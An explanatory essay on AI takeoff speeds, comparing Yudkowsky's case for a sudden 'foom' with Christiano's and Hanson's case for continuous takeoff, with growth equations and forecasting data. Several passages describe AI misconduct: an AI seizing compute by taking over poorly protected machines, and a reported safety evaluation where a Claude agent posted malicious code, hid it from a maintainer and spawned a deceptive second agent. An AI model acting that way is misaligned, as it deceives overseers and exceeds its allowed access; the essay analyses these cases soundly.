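# Automated AI research and the speed of takeoff: more research labour without a sudden jump

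## What takeoff, discontinuity and research labour mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that improves AI, such as writing training code, proposing changes to a model, running experiments and interpreting the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now write most of the code at the companies developing them. As AI takes over more of the remaining work, each generation may help to produce the next one sooner, and people have argued for decades about where such a loop would lead. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human intellectual work to far surpassing people at it. Much of the argument is about whether AI capability must jump if AI multiplies the labour going into AI research a hundredfold.

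The automated research workforce may well grow a hundredfold once AI can do all of the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of efficiency improvements would produce that growth over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much. The effect on AI capability is harder to predict, partly because the terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" conflate several different things.

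### Jump, speed and self-sustaining acceleration

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between roughly human-level AI and AI vastly beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used "slow" for a takeoff in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets the two definitions side by side. They measure different things, so a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could be over within a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), objected that "slow" had come to mean "smooth", and argued that a smooth takeoff may well finish earlier because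 AI contributes to AI development throughout, not only near the end.

It is clearer to keep three properties apart: whether capability jumps, how much calendar time the change takes, and whether the acceleration sustains itself.

A jump, or *discontinuity*, is a single step that delivers as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of the history of technology, measures its size by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it puts progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. The land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year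 to rising 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but no step was worth more than ten years when measured against a single straight line through all the records.

Whether a change counts as a discontinuity, however, depends on the trend it is compared with. Using steady linear or exponential growth as the baseline, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships. Using a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising, it found none above ten years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* raises the same difficulty for whole economies, since anyone who extrapolated the eighteenth century's progress into the nineteenth would have missed the industrial revolution. "No discontinuity" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a trend that is already accelerating can lead to very large changes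 without a break in the trend.

Speed means how much calendar time a takeoff takes. A *continuous* takeoff has no discontinuity, but it may still be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* says that progress can be continuous without years passing between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI. A *gradual* takeoff is a continuous one spread over years, in which slightly weaker systems change the world before stronger ones arrive.

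*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls acceleration *self-sustaining* when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (computing power). This excludes much of what people loosely call acceleration. For example, if a company's models improve faster every year because it keeps buying more chips, the acceleration ends when it stops buying them.

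"Intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances happening in months or less. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity; researchers expect such a model to stop matching reality before then. Chan and colleagues' more modest sense is the useful one here. An intelligence explosion caused by better software alone is a *software intelligence explosion*, and it requires self-sustaining acceleration.

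Suppose a measure of AI capability has doubled every year for a long time. Then a laboratory changes its training method, and within a week it has a model that scores a thousand times higher. This is a jump, because a thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, or ten years of progress in one step. If one system made such a jump by improving itself, and went from modest to overwhelming ability while its rivals did not improve, the jump would be a *foom*.

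Now suppose that no step is worth more than one doubling. Staff and chips stay constant, but AI does more and better research each round, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The first takes twelve months, the second nine, and the tenth less than one, so the whole thousandfold gain takes under four years. This takeoff is fast and self-reinforcing, but it has no discontinuity.

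In a gradual case, AI assistance shortens the doubling time from twelve months to eight. It then stays at eight, because work that AI cannot speed up limits progress. The same thousandfold gain takes nearly seven years. Hospitals, firms and ministries have about eight months to adjust to each model before one twice as capable appears.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a wiki, likewise has separate columns for the intelligence explosion and the discontinuity. It lists both for the "hard takeoff" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, but only the explosion for Christiano's slow takeoff. In the table, a discontinuity means that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, so a leap that every laboratory made in the same month would not qualify.

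### What goes into AI progress

*Research labour* is the thinking and hands-on work that people or AI systems put into research, adjusted for speed and skill. For people, a headcount gives a rough idea. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. AI labour is harder to count because it depends on how capable the models are and how much compute a company uses to run them for its own researchers, and companies publish almost nothing about that use. OpenAI did disclose in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share is only one ingredient of research labour, and it probably grew from a tiny base. We can infer little from its growth about *uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers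 get done.

Researchers also need *experiment compute* to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to the final training runs of released models. *Training compute*, the amount used in those final runs, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Spending has grown too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from an institute that tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in 2023. The remaining input is *data*, which ranges from web text to practice problems whose answers a computer can check. Very few public figures exist for spending on data.

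Research turns these inputs into better software, which is usually measured by its *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Improving efficiency has much the same effect as adding compute. If a new method halves the compute that a model needs, a company can train the same model at half the cost, or spend the same amount and train a stronger one.

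Nobody knows the overall rate of algorithmic progress well. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes much of the gain to better data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

A deeper problem with the measure is that part of the apparent improvement in software may come from running the same software on bigger computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small models to see what each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest appears only at larger scales. In their comparison, which Epoch AI recounts, the transformer (the design behind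 today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of a million billion operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A rate measured during years of rapid chip-buying may therefore not hold once compute stops growing.

### The growth equation

Most of the recent formal work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Chan and colleagues write it, apart from the choice of letters, as

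dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

A is software efficiency. E is research effort, which in this simple version means research labour alone. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising at a given moment.

The exponent l describes how much extra effort increases speed. If l is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. Ord assumes l is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate, an effect known as "stepping on toes".

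The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If b is 0, constant effort makes A grow by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If b is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

An exponent like l is also an *elasticity*, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If l is 0.5, 1% more research effort makes software progress about 0.5% faster, and a hundredfold increase in effort makes it ten times faster, because ten is the square root of 100. Cunningham and colleagues multiply elasticities to find the strength of a feedback loop. If 1% more capability added 0.5% to research effort, and l were 0.5, then 1% more capability would make progress about 0.25% faster.

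In this equation, a hundredfold increase in labour makes A grow faster from that day but does not change its level on the day itself. This does not settle the opening question, because the form of the equation rules out jumps. It cannot represent a single idea that multiplies efficiency a thousandfold overnight, or a new ability that appears all at once when A passes some threshold.

For simplicity, Chan and colleagues also leave any shortage of compute or data out of the equation. They represent full automation, the point at which AI can do every research task at least as well and as cheaply as people, by letting E grow in proportion to A. If software improvements halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Those extra researchers can then improve the software further, and the balance between l and b determines whether progress speeds up or fades.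 Ord points out that the number of workers multiplies in such a model but their intelligence does not, and prefers to call the result a "labour explosion". Ord considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### The views in dispute

Some people expect a sudden jump, in which one system or project goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a short burst. Their view follows the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. Others expect a continuous takeoff, in which slightly weaker systems come first and change the world before the strongest ones exist, even if the whole sequence runs quickly. Chan and colleagues consider it possible for acceleration to run away without a jump. AI research would then keep speeding up further AI research until years of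 progress fit into months, with no single step breaking from the trend. Epoch AI's essay leans towards a limited speed-up, in which AI makes research faster but scarce compute and other bottlenecks prevent runaway acceleration.

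## The case for a sudden jump

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

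"Unquestionably" does not follow, because each improvement may be smaller than the one before. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Something like this happens if ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the premise Good needed, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That may be true, but Good's three sentences contain no evidence for it.

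Good's argument also leaves open how long each design takes. It starts from a machine that is already far beyond people, so it doesn't address whether AI reaches that point gradually or in a leap. Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that question with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008, and the debate was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky (2013) discussed it at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His case for a sudden jump, or "foom", rests on four claims: a system that rewrites its own thinking differs in kind from a bigger team of researchers, ability has thresholds, existing hardware could run far better software, and one project can pull ahead of the rest of the world.

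### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1.

Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in small steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then settled. After one more pull of twelve inches, the level kept rising because k had reached 1.0006. The level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

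Even this pace depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reaction's speed therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how many neutrons it produces.

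For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" when k is below 1, where better AI helps only slightly to improve AI further. When k is just above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. An explosion needs k well above 1 and short rounds of improvement. An AI might shorten the rounds by rewriting its own software or renting more computers, since neither requires waiting for a new chip factory.

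Yudkowsky does not offer the resemblance to uranium as evidence. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and nobody can make such a calculation for AI. In Chicago, k passing 1 abruptly changed whether the growth in neutrons continued, but the neutron level itself climbed smoothly. An AI that crossed a similar threshold would produce a discontinuity only if its rounds of self-improvement were short enough to fit many years of ordinary progress into days or weeks.

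In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that AI is unlikely to stay near k = 1. *Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a process that feeds its gains back into itself should either peter out or "go FOOM", since a smooth and gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The 2013 paper illustrates the feedback with computer chips. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers ran on those computers, the second doubling would take nine months and the third four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe speed would actually become infinite, but he expects progress to speed up a great deal when researchers benefit from their own results, unless chips happen to get much harder to improve just as AI starts doing the research.

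A commenter on *Hard takeoff* objected that the post models reinvestment with the compound interest equation, dy/dt = my, in which m can take any value, so the equation fits slow growth as well as fast. The commenter is right about timing. A process can feed on itself and still take decades, and we can't tell how long it will take without measuring the growth rate.

### A mind that rewrites itself

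Yudkowsky expects the returns to be large because an AI could reinvest in its own mind, which people never could. Farming, science and computers all made human societies more productive, but the people using them still had the same brains. They could not enlarge those brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their methods of thinking, whereas an AI could do the equivalent of all three. *Hard takeoff* contrasts the fivefold growth of our ancestors' brains over about five million years with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

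The same post argues that a better mind is worth more than additional minds. A thousand scientists who have collectively read everything in their field are not equivalent to one scientist who has read it all, because they have to share ideas through speech, which is slow, while the one scientist can connect the ideas directly. Similarly, a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human.

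Extra research labour speeds up progress, but a company could run a million copies of a competent AI researcher without causing a foom. A foom requires one system to become able, within days or weeks, to do what no number of its predecessors could do together. More labour may bring forward the discovery that makes this possible, if such a discovery exists.

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the jump to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. The 2013 paper puts the likely starting point well below Good's ultraintelligence, because an AI could be very good at computer science without being good at, for example, persuading people. Yudkowsky guessed that the threshold lay between an improved version of the automatic program-optimisers of the time and a digital version of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, running faster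 and on more problems at once than any human designer.

AI already writes most of its developers' code, and no sudden jump has followed. This counts against the lower part of Yudkowsky's range. It is weaker evidence against the upper part, because an AI can write code well without being able to come up with the ideas for a new kind of AI. The prediction will get a fairer test as AI takes over more of the theoretical work.

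### Thresholds and the human example

Human evolution is the best-known evidence for foom. Yudkowsky draws two arguments from it, and they support different conclusions.

One argument, from Yudkowsky, is that greater intelligence kept bringing good returns all the way to the human level, even though evolution is a blind and very inefficient way to design brains. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains also grew as their design improved. If extra thinking had been worth little, a more efficient brain should have shrunk to save energy, since the human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply. This is evidence against a fizzle, at least up to the human level, but not evidence for a jump, because steady returns are compatible with steady progress.

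The other argument is that general intelligence may have a threshold, becoming far more powerful once the last necessary part is in place. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their brains have much the same layout, but only humans have been to the Moon. An AI project might likewise turn a mediocre system into an extraordinary one with one more modest change. In 2008 Yudkowsky called this argument "only a light suggestion", because the human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for many complex changes to accumulate.

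It is also hard to know how much of the gap between the species comes from the individual brain. People have language and writing, so one person's discovery can reach millions of others. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time threshold, a better brain may never again bring so large a gain. Yudkowsky replied that humanity may be only 1% of the way over it. AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another, whereas people have to teach them. This is plausible, but as the 2013 paper acknowledges, going from 1% to 99% could still bring a smaller benefit than reaching 1% did.

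Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply in 2018, which Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to pass on knowledge. There may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at these things but did not spread because they did little to help an individual chimpanzee reproduce. Once such abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they could improve very quickly. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should make each improvement as soon as they can find it, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

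Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions. Sales could jump like this only because management had been strangely unconcerned about profit for years.

Christiano's reply depends on evolution having missed something simple and on AI developers not making similar mistakes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who examined the reply in 2020, gave these two claims rough probabilities of 50% and 30%. On the first claim, Ngo thought it quite possible that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, for instance, the skill survives for twice as many copies on average, so a small gain in ability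 can produce a large gain in accumulated knowledge. Such a threshold would be a feature of intelligence itself, and AI might encounter it too.

AI developers have overlooked good ideas for long periods. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites the years when researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early neural networks. Modern networks also get their inner workings from training, and developers understand those workings poorly, so they can more easily miss something important.

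If the two claims are independent, Christiano's reply has only a 15% chance of being entirely right. A commenter made this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after following an argument through so many levels, one loses confidence that it is still about the right thing.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected to Ngo's argument in the comments, saying that evolution's skill as a designer was irrelevant because evolution was not selecting for culture at all. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Shah argued that even developers no cleverer than evolution would make continuous progress if they kept choosing the more useful system. His objection is a good one where developers can reach a better system through many small improvements. It has less force if the improvement comes from an idea nobody has tried, because developers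 can only choose among systems that already exist.

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to doubt the comparison. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Human culture prevented much of this loss. AI developers have no comparable loss to prevent, because they can copy a trained model or keep training it.

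Yudkowsky later answered, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that whatever evolution was selecting for, a few genetic changes to a chimpanzee-like brain evidently opened up many new abilities at once, so AI developers may stumble on such a change too. That is possible, but the human case shows at most that such thresholds exist. We cannot infer from it whether AI will cross one in a single step, or whether developers will already have obtained most of the benefit by other means.

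### Hardware waiting for better software

A *hardware overhang* exists when computers are already powerful enough to run much better AI than anyone knows how to write. The missing software could then cause a jump on the day it arrives, without anyone having to build new hardware. *Hard takeoff* points out that processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Once someone found the right way to make computers think, high-quality thought might suddenly run at computer speed.

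Yudkowsky gives an example of how extra hardware could cause a sudden jump. An AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then obtains 10,000 times as much computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly protected machines on the internet. Even if this makes its work only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement also runs on 10,000 times the hardware, so it helps more with finding the next one. In the chain-reaction analogy, the extra hardware raises k, as adding uranium to the pile would.

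Chess shows how much software can improve without more computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, was rated around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. But chess programmers made that gain in many steps over roughly a decade. A large overhang, or unused room for improvement, can shrink gradually, and it produces a jump only if one discovery uses up much of it at once.

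One important change since 2008 is that leading AI companies now use the computing power they buy, leaving few large clusters idle. A new method would have to use the same chips better, but that could still have a large effect. Ngo argues that if insights help more when there is more compute to apply them to, an idea found late will cause a bigger jump than the same idea found early. The transformer fits this pattern, since its advantage grew with scale in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, but its benefits arrived over years, as companies built larger clusters. The case to worry about is a method whose benefits appear only at a scale that companies have already reached but at which nobody has yet tried it.

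### One project ahead of the world

A jump in ability becomes a foom only if others cannot quickly copy it. Yudkowsky again compares humans with chimpanzees. Our ancestors kept moving further ahead because their genetic improvements did not spread to other apes. Countries, by contrast, can copy one another. China grew much faster than Australia in the years before 2013 because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced.

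AI progress could be concentrated in one project or spread across many. In the most local scenario that Yudkowsky describes, there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their designs differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. One of them then finds a basic improvement. If its nearest rival is a week behind, the leader may become capable enough in that week to shut the rival down. At the opposite extreme, many similar systems trade improvements freely, and none gets far ahead.

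Hanson objects that a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. The example in Hanson and Yudkowsky is Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 it demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. It then lost most of its funding and never came close to dominating anything. Yudkowsky considers large returns on self-improvement more decisive than any of this, because even a tiny lead would be enough if those returns were large enough. But he conceded that chess programs' rapid progress after their authors began sharing code had made the global scenario more credible.

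The industry today has some features of each scenario. There are few leading companies, and they keep much of their research secret. But their language models are all based on the transformer, so an idea that works for one company has a good chance of working for the others once they learn of it. How far ahead one company could get before then depends on how quickly it can turn the idea into a much stronger system.

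### Large training runs and the efficient brain

Most of these arguments come from a time when many people imagined an advanced AI as a program that would read and edit its own code. A commenter on *Hard takeoff*, writing as luzr, objected that the code would probably be short and already well optimised. The mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections, which the AI might be no better able to understand than we are to understand our brains. This describes today's language models fairly well. A model can improve the code that trains its successor, but the successor still has to go through a training run, which slows part of the feedback loop much as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile.

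Later events also weaken the 2013 scenario, in which a self-improving AI becomes clever enough to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build microscopic factories. By 2021 AlphaFold 2, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, could predict protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods, and it did not improve itself to get there. Yudkowsky had offered protein structure only as an example, so this does not refute foom, but it does show that a much narrower system can solve a problem that seemed to need a superhuman mind.

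Anyone who expects a foom in 2026 has to believe that large training runs have missed something. Yudkowsky made this argument about the models of 2021, calling their generality "weirdly shallow" because they covered many subjects without a chimpanzee's depth. On this view, there is a deeper and more efficient way of thinking that nobody has found yet, and progress so far is a poor guide to what will happen when someone does. Models have improved enormously since 2021, largely through more computing power and better data. Each such improvement makes it harder to argue that the existing approach is shallow, though a much better one could still exist.

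The brain is the best reason to think that a much more efficient learning method exists. It runs on about 20 watts, so in twenty years it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 100-megawatt data centre uses in about two minutes. A person also learns to talk, read and reason from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model. If a learning method as efficient as the brain's could run on existing chips, a company might train a far stronger system with the computers it already has, and a small group might do so with computers it could afford.

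Yudkowsky himself cited the brain's 20-watt power consumption in 2013 to show that even the brain is far from the physical limits. Each of its operations gives off roughly a million times more heat than the laws of thermodynamics require at room temperature, and its signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

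None of these figures measures how much a better algorithm could save. Some of the brain's efficiency comes from its physical construction, which software can't reproduce on a chip. Some of its ability to learn from little data comes from evolution, which shaped the brain before the person began to learn. Even a large gap in software could close gradually. If existing methods needed a thousand times more compute than the best possible ones, steady progress at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year would close the gap in three years. For a foom, most of that thousandfold gain would have to come from one discovery, and the discoverer would have to use it before anyone else caught up.

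## The case for a continuous takeoff

A discovery that brings a thousandfold gain would probably have a cruder predecessor that somebody would find first. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) based the best-known case for a continuous takeoff on this idea. He argued that for most things people want to make, it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version. He concluded that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, someone will build one that is merely very powerful, and that this weaker AI will already have transformed the economy and the balance of military power by the time the stronger one arrives.

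### The slightly worse version

Christiano answered most of the arguments for a jump by arguing that a weaker version of the supposed cause would come first. An AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that improves itself rapidly. Someone will train a smaller model and get part of the benefit before a company gets a leap by training one at enormous scale. If the best AI can spread through the economy much faster than earlier technologies did, a cruder AI will spread at some speed in between. Christiano accepted that there may be a threshold of generality, past which a system can learn almost anything, but he expected AI to cross it long before it became powerful enough to transform the world. Language models have fitted that guess fairly well so far, since they could discuss almost any subject, often badly, years before companies relied on them to write code.

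The argument has two premises. The first, that worse versions are easier to build, is hard to dispute. The second, that a slightly worse version has nearly as much effect, is false for some things. A bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river is useless, and a lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion. Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule and said he would be persuaded by an argument for a jump in AI as good as the one physics provided for the bomb. He did not think the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was such an argument, for the reasons given in the last section.

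Even if both premises hold, they establish only the order in which systems arrive. The slightly worse version could arrive five years or five weeks before the better one.

### The output-doubling test

Christiano predicted, in the test described in the first section, that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He expected AI to bring growth of perhaps 50% a year, years before it brought 100%. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth goes from 3% to something like 3,000% without a period of growth around 30% in between.

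"Slow" is a confusing name for a continuous takeoff, because AI has more impact at every date before overwhelming AI arrives. Suppose it arrives in 2035. In a fast takeoff, 2034 looks much like today with better chatbots, whereas in a slow one the economy has already doubled by 2034, armies depend on AI, and most people have had to change how they work. A company with a one-year lead would also find it harder to dominate in a slow takeoff, since its rivals would have very powerful AI too. Christiano compared gaining a year's lead in a world changing that quickly to inventing aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else.

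Fast and slow takeoffs call for different preparations. In a fast takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, whoever builds the first transformative AI controls what happens next, so it matters most that they have already solved the technical problems. The slower the takeoff, the more useful it is to build the ability to steer governments and companies as new systems keep arriving.

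Economic history gives the test some support. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on Christiano's blog, lists how many years each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. Growth sped up enormously, but no doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it. Going from a doubling time of about 20 years to one year, without intermediate doubling times, would break the pattern.

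In an article for AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found that it had, but not since about 3000 BC. The closest case since then came after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years without having doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before. It was not an exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen. The early exceptions are uncertain because estimates of ancient output are little more than guesses. But they coincide with the spread of farming, and some people expect AI to be a change of that size.

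### Many small ideas, many separate services

Robin Hanson defended a continuous takeoff in his debate with Yudkowsky, ten years before Christiano did. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights, and that in a whole economy these insights are spread across a very large number of firms and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates his view with the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and nobody could have named the day industrialisation happened. Hanson expected a capable AI to need a similarly large stock of separate skills and tools. He thought a project that withdrew from the world to improve itself would fall behind, because it would have to produce all of them alone.

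The record since then is mixed. Language models get most of their abilities from one general method, training a large network on huge amounts of text, and it replaced many specialised, hand-built programs. This is closer to the single powerful idea that Yudkowsky had in mind. But the text came from millions of people, the method improved through many small steps, and several companies now use it with nearly equal results.

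Hanson thought that widely shared progress could be fast. He divided economic history into foraging, farming and industry, and estimated that the economy grew more than fifty times as fast in each era as in the one before. After a similar increase following industry, the world economy would double every few weeks or months. This could happen without any single project pulling ahead of the others.

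The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI research itself in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described AI as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a network, while others collect data, run the training or test the result. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can improve itself without any single agent that rewrites its own mind or has the goal of gaining power. People would still choose the aims and decide what to release. Drexler thought this kind of automated research was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, so he was giving a different account of how one might happen rather than predicting a limited speed-up.

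AI companies have followed Drexler's picture only in part. They improve their models through a long series of separate steps, with many copies of a model working on different ones. But they use the same general model for most of the steps, and they increasingly run it as an agent that pursues a goal over many actions. Giving an agent a limited task does not always limit its behaviour. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent trying to complete a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

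### Would world output register the change?

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the speed of takeoff in 2021. One of Yudkowsky's main objections was that world output might barely change before the decisive moment, because regulators and customers take years to accept a new technology, while a dangerous AI could act without their permission. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* uses self-driving cars as an example. AI might be able to drive well a few years before it could destroy the world, but lobbying governments to allow the cars could take longer than that.

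A smooth trend can also look abrupt to people living through it. The same essay gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Historians who later found the right quantity to plot would see a steady trend, but this would not have helped anyone at the time.

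Christiano later worked through some of the arithmetic in a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post that raised a similar objection. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, so that world output is the sum of human and AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. If people produce one unit a year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from just over one unit to two over those four years. With ordinary growth in human output, this is slightly more than a doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

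If AI's part instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Over the previous four years, ordinary growth plus that eighth falls far short of a doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases, without any jump in capability.

Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year at the time, but expected several things to slow the takeoff. People and AI produce more together than separately as long as each can do things the other can't. The number of chips and factories grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Investment in AI could not keep rising at the same rate once it reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

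He also gave a reason to expect the opposite. Companies may put a large share of their AI labour into AI research, where few people work. If half of it went there, AI progress would speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The loop could then be well under way while AI was still a small part of the world economy.

Christiano had given a fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In the comment he raised this to between 40% and 50%, though mostly for takeoffs that would only narrowly fail the test. He put less than 10% on what he called "teleportation", roughly the case in which extremely advanced AI appears in a world that weaker AI has hardly affected. He thought the biggest question was probably how much revenue general AI systems would earn before they transformed the world. If that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, the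 takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how investors valued AI's future.

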